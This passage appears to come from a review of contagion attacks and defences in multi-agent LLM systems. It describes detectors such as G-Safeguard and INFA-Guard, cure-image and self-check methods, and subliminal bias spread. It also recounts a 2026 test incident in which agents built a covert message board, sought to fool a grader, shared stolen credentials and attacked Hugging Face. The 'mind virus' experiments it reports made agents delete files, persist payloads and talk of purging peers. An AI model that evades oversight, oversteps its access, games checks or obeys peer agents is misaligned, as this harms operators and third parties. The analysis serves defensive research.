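In most of the tests, agents discussed a question while some of them argued for a wrong answer. Other tests used malicious instructions in tools or false information planted in memory. Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer incorrectly, so it includes honest mistakes. In a chain of GPT-4o-mini agents answering common-sense questions, the rate rose from 29 to 46 per cent over three rounds without a defence, but was 28 per cent with G-Safeguard. In random networks of DeepSeek-V3 agents, it rose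 from 24 to 76 per cent without the defence and to 32 per cent with it. G-Safeguard kept the rate near its starting level, as expected of a method that stops errors spreading but does not correct them.

G-Safeguard did not always help. When the agents used Claude 3.5 Haiku, tool attacks succeeded more often with G-Safeguard than without it in all four topologies. In the chain, for example, the success rate was 29 per cent with it and 21 per cent without. This may be because G-Safeguard cut off honest agents that would have helped the others resist.

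### Separate treatment for attackers and infected agents

Cutting off the original attacker does nothing about the agents it has already persuaded. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats these agents as a separate group. It defines an infected agent as one that the attacker does not control directly and that resisted the attack at first but later gave in.

To test whether the distinction mattered, they let attackers act for one round and then compared a defence that dealt only with the attackers with one that also dealt with infected agents. The final attack success rate under the attackers-only defence was 11 per cent higher for memory attacks and 30 per cent higher for tool attacks. The rate also kept rising after the attackers had been dealt with, so the infected agents were spreading the attack.

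INFA-Guard uses a graph similar to G-Safeguard's but gives each agent two probabilities, one of being an attacker and one of being infected. It also compares each agent's messages with those from the previous round, because an infected agent has changed its position.

INFA-Guard is built on the assumption that agents catch infections only from their neighbours. Sometimes it flags an agent as infected but finds no attacker or infected agent next to it. It then removes the flag if the agent is more than two hops from any known attacker and its probability of infection is not rising much. Otherwise, it also flags the most suspicious neighbour. This works only if the graph shows every route between agents. A payload in a shared folder could infect an agent whose neighbours are all clean, and INFA-Guard might then flag one of them.

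INFA-Guard replaces an attacker with a copy of the agent that seems least likely to be an attacker, including that agent's role, memory and tools. It keeps an infected agent in the team, but has a language model rewrite the agent's reply to remove anything harmful or wrong. The connections between agents stay in place, so correct information can spread back through the team. Copying an agent works in these tests because the agents do much the same job. In the invoice team, though, replacing the planner with a copy of the coding agent would leave no agent to do the planning.

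Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with several earlier defences. AgentSafe restricts which information agents can see and checks their identities. Challenger has agents question each other's answers, and Inspector adds a reviewer that corrects messages. AgentXposed, from *Who's the Mole?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), is designed to find agents with hidden aims. It questions suspicious agents and, in the version shown here, removes those it identifies. The table gives the attack success rate in per cent after three rounds in random networks, first for GPT-4o-mini and then for Qwen3-235B.

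| Defence | Common-sense questions | Knowledge questions | Maths problems | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59 / 79 | 41 / 58 | 18 / 11 | 68 / 14 | 38 / 44 |
| G-Safeguard | 32 / 26 | 18 / 23 | 7 / 3 | 13 / 7 | 18 / 13 |
| AgentSafe | 56 / 76 | 35 / 64 | 31 / 10 | 12 / 0 | 24 / 48 |
| AgentXposed | 49 / 78 | 41 / 60 | 36 / 11 | 50 / 8 | 25 / 44 |
| Challenger | 46 / 73 | 44 / 61 | 14 / 16 | 28 / 7 | 28 / 54 |
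| Inspector | 27 / 76 | 19 / 51 | 12 / 16 | 24 / 5 | 26 / 34 |
| INFA-Guard | 23 / 13 | 15 / 20 | 7 / 3 | 2 / 4 | 6 / 9 |

INFA-Guard had the lowest rate, or tied for it, in every test except the tool attack on Qwen3, where AgentSafe did better. Its average was about 6 percentage points below G-Safeguard's. Some individual differences may be chance, because each test seems to have had only 60 tasks. Zhou and colleagues also report how often the majority of agents got a task right, and most of those figures are multiples of one sixtieth. When the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, the majority answered about 46 of 60 common-sense questions correctly under INFA-Guard and 41 under G-Safeguard. For memory attacks, the figures were 58 and 50.

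The rewriting step may also make INFA-Guard look better than it is. GPT-4o does the rewriting and is prompted to give the correct answer. When the agents run on the weaker GPT-4o-mini, part of the improvement may come from a stronger model answering the question, an advantage G-Safeguard doesn't have.

### Where the graph detectors could fail

Neither paper shows how often its detector would disrupt a healthy team. Wang and colleagues report that G-Safeguard's accuracy at recognising attackers was mostly above 75 per cent for memory attacks and above 80 per cent in the role-playing system CAMEL, but these figures don't measure how often it cut off an innocent agent. Zhou and colleagues give no false-alarm rate, and every comparison in the table involves an attack. If a detector wrongly flagged 5 per cent of clean agents in each round, a clean team of eight would have at least one false alarm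 in about a third of rounds. Honest dissenters may be most at risk, because the attackers in many of these tests argued against the correct answer, and an agent that is right when its colleagues are wrong could look much the same.

The evidence on new topologies is better. G-Safeguard was trained on teams of eight agents and worked in much larger ones without retraining. It reduced the attack success rate after three rounds from 51 to 12 per cent with 65 agents and from 23 to 2 per cent with 80. INFA-Guard reduced it from 21 to 9 per cent with 20 agents and from 17 to 9 per cent with 50. Both also worked in networks shaped like chains, trees and stars. However, the agents in these networks had the same kinds of conversation as in training. Conversations in a team writing software might be quite different.

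An attacker could also adapt to both defences, because their code is public. The attacker could run a copy and reword the payload until the detector stopped flagging it. Search programs have defeated marking and sandwich defences in much the same way. Zhou and colleagues did not test such an attack.

An attacker cannot get past either detector by putting an instruction to ignore the payload in the message, because the small language model that reads the messages only turns them into numbers and does not follow instructions. The attacker would have to find wording that produces harmless-looking numbers. INFA-Guard's rewriting step is more vulnerable, because it gives GPT-4o the infected reply and the messages from other agents. A payload that worked on GPT-4o could survive in the rewritten reply.

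### A cure that spreads between agents

Adversarial images need a different treatment, because an infected agent can carry the image in its album while its messages look normal. Wu and colleagues developed Cowpox, which spreads a "cure" image that the agents' search program ranks above the adversarial one. An agent with both images in its album sends the cure, and the agent that receives it does the same. Fewer agents then send the adversarial image, which is meant to bring the infection below the threshold of β ≤ 2γ.

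Ma and colleagues describe the contest with equations like those for the infection itself. Let r be the share of agents that are infected and o the share that have the cure. If a cured agent converts an infected one with probability a, and an infected agent converts a cured one with probability b, the cured share grows each round by

(a − b) × r × o / 2

at the expense of the infected share. The cure wins if a is greater than b, but it has to spread from agent to agent, which takes time. With a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and no untouched agents left, the cured share would take about 15 rounds to grow from 1 to 50 per cent. In the *Agent Smith* experiments, the adversarial image infected more than 80 per cent of agents in about that time. A cure that starts with few agents may therefore end an outbreak without preventing most of the infections.

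This is roughly what Ma and colleagues found when they tested Cowpox. With LLaVA-1.5 and one version of the image, infection peaked at 41 per cent of agents and fell to 7 per cent by round 24, although 95 per cent had been infected at some point. Cowpox did worse with Qwen2-VL, where infection peaked at 83 per cent and was still 67 per cent at round 24. Cowpox competes with Ma and colleagues' own method, so they may not have used the settings that suit it best.

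Ma and colleagues' main objection is that the cure does not really restore agents. The search program now picks the cure no matter what the agent plans to discuss, just as it picked the adversarial image before. They argue that this makes the agents' conversations alike and suppresses the harmful behaviour without removing its cause. They conclude from their equations that the variety of pictures agents choose must fall almost to zero as the cure takes over.

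Their own measurements support this only in part. Over 64 rounds with LLaVA-1.5, the variety of pictures under Cowpox was 41 to 60 per cent of that in a clean population, compared with 27 to 29 per cent in an undefended one. The agents' conversations were about as varied as in a clean population, but their average content moved further from normal than with Ma and colleagues' method. The cure therefore seems to have changed what the agents talked about more than it made them sound alike.

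The claim that infected agents never really recover also depends on how long one waits. An image that agents have stopped sending should drop out of a ten-picture album after about 20 rounds. Wu and colleagues say they have proved that the cure returns every infected agent to normal if the conversations go on long enough. Even then, the cure would stay in the agents' albums and keep displacing pictures that suited their plans better.

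Cowpox works without identifying which agents are infected, so it needs no detector that could raise false alarms or be fooled by the payload. However, clean agents get the cure too. Ma and colleagues point out that an attacker could create an image that the search program ranks even higher than the cure. The cure's spread also depends on the topology, because it travels along the same connections as the infection. In a line of agents, a cure released behind the infection would advance by at most one agent per round, so it would never overtake an infection moving at the same speed.

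### Checking an agent before its next conversation

Ma and colleagues avoid the race by having each agent check itself before it talks to anyone. Their method, Foresight-Guided Local Purification, has four steps:

1. The agent plays four invented characters, arranged in two pairs. Each pair has a practice conversation that follows the same steps as a real one and uses the agent's real album.
2. A program measures how much the pictures and the conversations vary. The characters of a clean agent should choose different pictures and say different things, while those of an infected agent keep choosing the adversarial image and repeating its harmful text. If both kinds of variety fall below limits set with clean agents, the program treats the agent as infected.
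3. The program compares the practice conversations with those from the previous round. A sudden change suggests that the image has only just arrived, so the program deletes the newest picture and the latest exchange.
4. If little has changed, the image has probably been there for a while. The program splits the album in half and tests each half. It keeps halves that seem clean and goes on splitting the others until they contain no more than three pictures, which it deletes.

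In populations of 128 agents, four of which had the image at the start, at most 5.47 per cent of agents (seven, possibly including the original four) were ever infected. In most settings the figure was zero, because the program deleted the image before the first real conversation. It was also zero with InternVL2 and Qwen2-VL.

In a separate test with 800 agents, the check missed up to 12 per cent of infected agents and wrongly flagged between 6 and 7 per cent of clean ones. (Ma and colleagues write that 70 per cent of these agents were infected, but the error rates they report are consistent with about 30 per cent.) If every agent ran the check in every round, a clean agent would have about four false alarms in 64 rounds and could lose several pictures. In tests on albums with up to two adversarial images, the deletion step removed 98 per cent of those images and kept 81 per cent of the clean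 pictures. Losing clean pictures does no harm here because they are random, but an agent might need the files it deletes.

Many of the false alarms probably occur because the check uses so few conversations. As Ma and colleagues write the formula, four characters give the program only two pictures to compare. A clean agent with ten equally likely pictures would pick the same one both times in 10 per cent of checks, which is close to the 12 per cent false-alarm rate they found when they used the variety of pictures alone. Using eight characters instead of four lowered the rate for the full check from about 7 to about 5.5 per cent but doubled the time it took.

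The defence seems to add a lot to the agents' normal work. Each agent has at least two practice conversations per round, and a real conversation involves two agents, so there are at least four practice conversations for every real one. Ma and colleagues suggest running the practice conversations while the agents are idle. They report that a check with four characters takes twice as long as one with a single character, but this comparison does not measure how much the defence adds to normal work.

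The method did not always preserve variety either. With InternVL2, the variety of pictures over 64 rounds was 54 per cent of the clean level, even though no agent became infected. Cowpox preserved less, at 18 per cent.

Ma and colleagues argue that attackers would find it hard to adapt, because an image must be chosen repeatedly to spread and this repetition makes it detectable, but they did not test this. The program flags an agent only if both the pictures and the conversations lack variety, so an attacker could try to keep the conversations varied. An image designed to spread quietly at first, like those in the failed *Agent Smith* attacks, might pass the check before it did any visible harm.

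Because each agent checks only itself, the topology should make little difference, although Ma and colleagues tested only random pairing. The infected model processes the adversarial image during the practice conversations, but a separate calculation produces the verdict, so the model cannot simply report that it is clean. However, the check works only for agents that run it. An attacker who adds their own agent to an open system can leave out the check and keep sending the image.

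### Agents that hide their intent

The detectors so far look for an agent whose behaviour stands out. Xie and colleagues studied teams in which one agent tries to do damage while appearing cooperative. They gave it one of four tactics:

- It argues for a solution that is defensible but worse than the best one.
- It gradually shifts the discussion to a different problem.
- It presents invented facts as common knowledge.
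- It slows the team down with unnecessary detail and checks.

The first three tactics made the team's answers less accurate. In teams of GPT-4o-mini agents without a leader, the share of programming tasks solved fell from 84 to 51 per cent when the agent shifted the problem, and to 55 per cent when it invented facts. Slowing the team down barely affected accuracy, but on one set of knowledge questions it increased the amount of text the agents processed by 68 per cent. An operator who checked only the answers would not notice this attack until they saw the higher bill.

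AgentXposed looks for such agents by monitoring their apparent personality. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a personality model that includes honesty and humility. If an agent's scores later change by more than one point on average, the system questions it using an approach based on the Reid technique, a police interrogation method. The system adapts its questions to the agent's answers, updates the scores, and identifies the malicious agent by how much its scores have changed. An agent that was malicious from the start has no honest behaviour to compare with, so detecting it depends largely on whether the questions can change its scores.

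The results are consistent with tests of 80 malicious agents for each combination of tactic and team structure. AgentXposed's best result in these tests was against agents arguing for worse solutions in a hierarchical team, where it found 62 of the 80 and wrongly accused 12 others. Its worst was against agents slowing down a team without a leader, where it found 45 and wrongly accused 14. It did much better against agents that made no effort to hide, finding up to 95 per cent of them. Xie and colleagues tested detection in three team structures, but only on conversations about one set of multiple-choice questions.

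AgentXposed is also the most vulnerable of these detectors to the payload, because a language model reads the suspected agent's messages and scores how honest they seem. An attacker who knew about the questioning could prepare the agent for it, or try to inject instructions into the scoring model.

Removing an agent that it flags can make things worse. Removal improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points in several tests, but reduced it on programming tasks in all three team structures, perhaps because the team had lost a useful member. On those tasks, reminding the agent of its proper role instead of removing it raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points. When Zhou and colleagues tried AgentXposed on maths problems with GPT-4o-mini, removing agents raised the attack success rate from 18 to 36 per cent. Limits on what every agent may do avoid this problem, because nobody has to identify the malicious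 one.

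## 2026: harmful behaviour that spreads without a copied prompt

Most of the defences so far look for something specific, such as a payload in a message or an agent that behaves oddly. They have less to detect when agents influence each other through messages that contain no jailbreak. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) passed a preference along a chain of six agents without any of them mentioning it. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents joined an attack on another company, although no outside attacker had jailbroken the agent that first brought them together.

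### A preference hidden in a number

Language models contain associations that make no sense to people. In 2025, researchers described *subliminal learning*, in which a model with some bias writes meaningless data, and a second model trained on these data picks up the bias. A prompt can have a similar effect without training. In *Thought Virus*'s main example, an agent instructed in its system prompt to love the number 613 becomes more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal. Researchers have not fully explained why this happens.

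Weckbecker and colleagues tested whether such a bias could spread. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers on a single agent and, for each of ten animals, chose the ten numbers that most increased the agent's preference for that animal. They then arranged six agents in a chain, all running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They instructed the first agent in its system prompt to favour one of the chosen numbers, and in a user message to spread its love of that number. The other five had ordinary system prompts. Each agent wrote to the next, and afterwards the researchers asked every agent 200 times for its favourite animal, with its messages still in its input. They ran 20 conversations for each number and discarded those in which an agent had named the animal (under 1 per cent).

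In a second topology, the conversation travelled back up the chain to the first agent after it reached the last one. This made no significant difference, and a small Llama model gave similar results.

### How the bias fades

After the conversation, the first agent named the lion 427 times as often as the model normally does, on average over the ten chosen numbers. The last agent named it 3.1 times as often. A conversation about ten random numbers also made the first agent name the lion about 21 times as often, so part of the increase does not depend on which number is chosen. The table therefore compares the chosen numbers with random ones. A value of 1 means that the chosen numbers had no more effect than random numbers.

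| Animal | First agent | 1 hop | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops | 5 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Orangutan | 79.4 | 8.4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Median of all ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

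The difference from random numbers was statistically significant for six of the ten animals after three hops, five after four hops and three after five hops. Weckbecker and colleagues also report increases of up to sevenfold at the last agent, but this figure compares the best of the ten chosen numbers with the average of the random ones, and the best of ten random numbers would also exceed that average.

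The bias is also very small in absolute terms by the end of the chain. The number with the strongest effect made the first agent name the lion 1,386 times as often as normal. Since no agent can name it more than 100 per cent of the time, the normal rate must be below 0.08 per cent. The last agent named the lion 9.4 times as often as normal, which is less than 0.7 per cent of the time, so somebody using that agent would hardly notice the bias.

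### The effect on truthfulness

A preference for lions is harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues ran a second experiment with TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions. They gave 684 multiple-choice questions from it to a chain of three agents. This time they chose ten "deceitful" numbers, which lowered a single agent's score the most, and ten "truthful" numbers, which gave the highest scores.

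Before any conversation, the model answered 78.7 per cent of the questions correctly. The third agent answered 73.8 per cent correctly on average after a conversation about a deceitful number, and 74.2 per cent after one about a truthful number. Most of the loss of about 5 percentage points therefore came from having any conversation about a number in the model's input. The choice of number accounted for 0.4 points, or about three of the 684 questions. The gap between the deceitful and truthful scores was 1.0 points for the first agent and 0.6 for the second.

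These gaps are unlikely to be chance, and the third agent had no contact with the first. But the gaps are much smaller than the effect of openly telling the model to behave badly, which lowered its score to 63.4 per cent. Weckbecker and colleagues call the smaller effect modest and suggest that searching beyond three-digit numbers might reveal a stronger one. Their February preprint had "viral misalignment" in its title, which seems too strong for a difference of three questions. The version of *Thought Virus* listed for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, replaces that phrase with "spreading subliminal biases".

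### What a filter would find

A filter on the messages between these agents would find a number and some enthusiasm for it, but no harmful request and no mention of the lion. The number and the lion are connected only inside the model. Rewording the messages would probably not help either, because a paraphrase would normally keep the number 613. In the restaurant experiment of Men and colleagues, by contrast, the attack faded because agents dropped the optimised string when they answered in their own words.

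Weckbecker and colleagues did not include filtering or paraphrasing in their main experiments, although they conclude that their attack evades both. The planner in the invoice team has no reason to tell the coding agent how much it likes 613, so the message would look odd to anyone who read it, and a filter that checked whether messages were relevant to the job might well stop it. An attacker could try to hide the number among real invoice numbers. It is unclear whether merely mentioning a number would have the same effect as praising it, because the first agent in these experiments had instructions to spread its love of the number.

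The attacker also needs control of the first agent's system prompt. Weckbecker and colleagues suspect that a prompt injection would work instead, which would give a filter something to look for at the point of entry, but they leave this for future research. They also point out that each model has its own associations. An agent running a different model might therefore repeat the number without acquiring the bias, as could also happen with adversarial images. (An agent can also spread an idea by openly arguing for it, which Papadopoulos and colleagues studied.)

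### Agents that found each other during a test

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but the isolation failed, and the agents used a shared service as a message board.

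METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed account of what happened on the board. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. About 1,200 agents used the board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

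The agent that started the main board had concluded that its task was impossible, and it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had written 1,188 messages. The incident may show how misbehaviour spreads among agents once some have started it on their own, but it is not evidence of how easily an outsider could infect an agent, because nobody had attacked the first one.

The agents soon worked out the secret strings without solving their tasks. However, they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the strings. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader, and came to hope that data held by Hugging Face would show how it worked.

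On 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and another repeated it and posted the method on the board. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent of them joined the attack. Agents that discovered the board during the attack also joined in very quickly. The activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped running at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day.

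A shared board resembles the full message histories in the *Prompt Infection* experiments, where an instruction that appears once reaches every agent. Any agent that read the board could get everything on it directly, without another agent relaying it. The speed of the attack is therefore weak evidence of how such behaviour would travel along a chain, where each agent has to pass it on.

### Evidence that the board changed what agents did

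The board changed what the agents could do. They shared stolen credentials, working methods and thousands of files, and METR thinks they achieved things a single agent could not have managed even with much more time. The board also gave them a common target. An agent working alone might have cheated in some other way, but it would probably not have attacked Hugging Face on the same day as hundreds of others.

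It is harder to show that the board made agents more *willing* to misbehave. One agent recognised that the attack was outside the scope of its task, then decided to continue, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". METR also had a language model classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 joined for information about the grader or access to it, 89 for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 because another agent had given them an assignment, and 21 to help their peers.

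These numbers are inconclusive. METR had no time to check the classifications carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made them, was one of the two models that took part in the attack. An agent's stated reason may not be the real cause of its behaviour. Agents may also have picked up the reason from the board, where others warned newcomers about the strict grader that did not exist.

Better evidence comes from agents that gave up their own chances of success. Some of the group's experiments required an agent to risk crashing or to end its run early so that others could learn from the result. Other agents recruited volunteers and pressured those who hesitated. One agent with a large remaining budget worried that it was throwing away its chance of success, but agreed after others urged it. An agent that only wanted a high score for itself would have had little reason to do this. However, many of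 the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own attempts by seeing the secret string, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

Messages from peers sometimes made agents behave better. One agent found that it could email the owner of a private dataset and asked the board whether it should. Another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person), and the first agent dropped the idea. This restraint was very limited, since both agents were using access that they should not have had.

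Refusals were rare. METR describes one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and stayed out of it. No agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six that considered doing so. Some treated the board as the authority to report to.

### Evidence that the board attracted agents already inclined to cheat

Most agents found the board while looking for a way around a task they could not solve. OpenAI reported in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 per cent, had never been solved by any of its models. These tasks made up 93 per cent of those discussed on the board. On average, each unsolved task came up nearly 50 times as often as each of the others. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to reach the board.

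The agents on the board were therefore an unusual group. They were a small minority of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched, and most of them had already begun to explore forbidden methods. Over 90 per cent of this group joined the attack, but agents doing ordinary work might join at a different rate if they came across such a board.

In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks that the group made the agents' misbehaviour worse, but that it is unclear by how much. Agents that were already cheating may have been easier to influence because their peers' behaviour helped to justify their own. This might also explain why none of them tried to stop the attack. Anderson published his post on the same day as the OpenAI and METR reports and relied on earlier public information, but the reports' findings support his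 caution.

The two explanations are compatible. OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between peers, and says the messages made models deviate from their goals. The difficulty of the tasks can explain which agents reached the board, but not why so many of them turned to Hugging Face on 11 July, since their tasks were just as impossible the day before. But a working method also became available that day, so the agents may have gained an opportunity without becoming more willing to misbehave.

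To measure the board's effect on willingness, researchers would have to give agents the same impossible tasks, methods and credentials, but no sign that other agents were using them. They could also show the board to agents with solvable tasks. The incident provides neither comparison. Anderson cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model did alone, so such an effect is at least plausible.

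### When the agents are copies of each other

About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of a model in the same situation tend to reach the same conclusion, so many of the seven hundred agents that joined the attack might have done so without seeing others join. Their joining is therefore much weaker evidence of persuasion than it would be if they were seven hundred different people.

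METR's account of personal mailboxes shows how hard it can be to tell imitation from coincidence. One agent created a mailbox on the board on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later, a second agent ran into a similar problem with the crowded board and created its own mailbox, seemingly without having seen the first. Several hours after that, another agent looked at a mailbox that was seven minutes old and copied the arrangement, mentioning the new convention in its reasoning. Only this last case is clearly imitation. Without the transcripts, all of them would have looked like one habit spreading between agents.

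Anderson distinguishes two ways that many agents can come to misbehave. The misbehaviour can spread from agent to agent, or something in their shared environment can set it off in many of them, much as an illness can pass from person to person or come from food that everyone ate. He argues that developers underestimate such *correlated failures*, which do not require any agent to have a secret long-term goal.

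Cutting the connections between agents slows misbehaviour that they pass to each other, but it doesn't stop misbehaviour that has a shared cause, such as a batch of impossible tasks. Using different models may help in both cases, because they are less likely to react in the same way. Anderson recommends monitoring a group of agents with a model from a different family. METR had a related problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. The model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and one of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had behaved maliciously.

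A shared model can also make misbehaviour return after an operator has deleted every message. Agents had used an earlier message board in the same service. OpenAI, which did not yet understand how important the board was, erased it on 6 July when replacing the service after an outage. By 8 July, agents had built a new one. OpenAI notes that the research model behind most of this activity had been in training while agents had access to such a board. The habit may therefore have survived in the model's weights, although a capable agent could also have come up with the idea independently.

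Changing the model did not stop later agents from reusing what earlier agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found access keys and code in shared storage and used them to regain control of the service. They could do this from the files alone, without communicating with the earlier agents.

### How far the training and test conditions matter

OpenAI ran these tests without several safeguards it uses in its products, to measure the models' full hacking ability. Anderson stresses that OpenAI had deliberately turned off monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse hacking tasks. He adds that it was unclear how much safety training the models had received.

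Some monitoring remained. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about an earlier run, and OpenAI's staff traced the alert to agents using an improvised message board. The staff decided they did not need to stop the run. In this case, the failure was in their response to the warning.

After the incident, OpenAI ran preliminary tests of how often its models would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate fell more than a hundredfold when the models had the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses in its products, which suggests that such an attack would be much less likely in normal use. However, this is the company's own result, and the tests didn't measure how readily agents follow peers that have already broken in.

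The agents' training may also have made them unusually cooperative. OpenAI trains its models to divide work among several agents through an official tool. When it reviewed past training, it found that agents had occasionally improvised other ways to communicate, even when the tool was switched off, and that the training had rewarded this. During one training run, the rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they were not supposed to, rose sharply.

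According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training the models as *subagents*, which take tasks from a coordinating agent, was an important reason they deferred to other agents. A researcher told METR something similar, and METR notes that agents may have mistaken requests on the board for legitimate instructions. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through other agents. If their training explains this obedience, models trained in other ways might be harder to recruit. But developers have strong commercial reasons to train agents to work together, so the same tendency could appear elsewhere.

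### Contact between copies of Mythos 5

Some evidence of this comes from another company's model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. On 4 August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported that during a cybersecurity test the model had pressured the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. According to Anderson, AISI also found that instances of Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate with agents in other test runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created.

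As in the OpenAI incident, agents in runs that should have been separate found each other through something they could all access. Agents from two companies have now done this, which makes it less likely that the behaviour is specific to one research model. But contact alone is weak evidence of influence, because an instance that uses another's account may already have planned to do the same thing. Anderson thinks the agents already involved in misbehaviour may have been the most open to influence here too.

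Anderson considers the coordination in the Mythos case less serious than in the OpenAI case. He thinks Anthropic probably trains its models as subagents in a similar way, but the company has not confirmed this. The Mythos case therefore cannot show whether agents without such training would also seek each other out.

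## August 2026: how far current models can be persuaded to pass a harmful idea on

Papadopoulos and colleagues studied what happens when one agent tries to persuade others to adopt an idea and promote it in turn. They call such an idea a *mind virus*. This influence is more open than in *Thought Virus*, where agents passed on a preference without mentioning it. In almost all of the experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, nothing copies the idea automatically, so it spreads only if each agent agrees to pass it on.

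The researchers tested two kinds of payload. Four were ideologies meant to change what agents care about. Two of these were mostly harmless (the welfare of whales and of AI systems), and two were harmful (world dominance by one country, and "AI supremacy", the rule of AI over humans). The other four payloads asked for a specific action, such as deleting a user's files. A language model wrote candidate payloads, the researchers scored them by how well they spread, and the model revised the best ones over several generations. The researchers used Kimi K2.5, an open model, for most of this work because Claude models refused to do it.

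### One persuader in a team of six

The first experiments used six coding agents that shared a folder and a list of programming tasks. Five had ordinary instructions, while the sixth had the payload as its system prompt and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. The five ordinary agents were then told that their context was about to be wiped and got one more turn to write down what mattered to them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3 for how strongly it promoted the ideology, and only a 3 counted as an infection.

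An agent that retold a story about whales and passed it on scored only 1 on this test. To score 3, it had to adopt the cause, for example by building a tool for whale research. The test therefore measures conviction better than spread, and an agent that relays the payload without believing it counts as clean.

The AI supremacy payload spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. The harmless ideologies spread more widely, including among Haiku agents. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that more capable models may resist harmful ideologies better, but note that the models also differ in other ways.

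The comparison between models is not quite even, because the harmful payloads were tuned only on Gemini 3 Flash. Every attempt to tune one on Haiku had failed, which is good evidence that Haiku is resistant. The GPT-5.4 result shows only that a payload made for a different model did not work on it.

In one run with Haiku, the infected agent asked its colleagues about their work in messages full of references to whales and the deep sea, then proposed a project to record whale sounds. The others joined in and sent each other technical details. They wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact researchers, although they had no email.

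In the AI supremacy runs with Gemini, agents abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos, and changed start-up files so that the message would reappear later. In one of 20 trials, an agent tried to send a slogan to the cloud service that hosted its test machine. Agents also discussed isolating or "purging" other agents that had not joined, and some of these discussions took place between agents that had started out clean.

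Agents can also become hostile to each other without a mind virus. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Co-Authored Study Finds AI 'Mind Viruses' That Spread Between Agents* describes a test that Anthropic published in the same week, in which three Claude agents received conflicting instructions for one coding project and did not know about each other. The agents escalated to what Anthropic called sabotage before some of them negotiated truces.

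In most runs, the original agent could write to all five others and did much of the persuading itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested a setup in which it could write to only one agent, which could then write to the rest. Spread fell sharply, because the agent in the middle usually failed to convince anyone else. In the invoice team, the planner would be the agent in the middle. But the payloads had been selected for their success when one agent could reach all the others. An attacker who selected payloads for their ability to spread through an intermediary might do better, as the next experiments showed.

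### A chain of agents that forget

To study longer routes, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a chain of short meetings. Two agents, each with its own computer, connect and exchange messages for up to ten turns each. The software then wipes their context, so each agent keeps only what it has saved in its files. If the agent that was clean before the meeting is now infected, it restarts and meets other clean agents, and so on.

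The set-up imitates OpenClaw. Each agent has a memory file and an editable personality file, SOUL.md, which the software loads into the system prompt. In the standard condition, the clean agents have OpenClaw's default SOUL.md.

For action payloads, an agent counted as infected if its files contained the payload and instructions likely to make the agent spread it at its next meeting. This comes closer to measuring spread than the memory score in the coding team. The researchers ran the same number of meetings at every hop, divided equally among the infected agents. An infection rate of 50 per cent at the fifth hop therefore means that half of the meetings at that hop produced a new infection, not that half of a population was infected.

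The four action payloads made agents create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, secretly add a mark to code they saved, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. The infection rate dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly level. A fifth payload, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku but had some success on Gemini.

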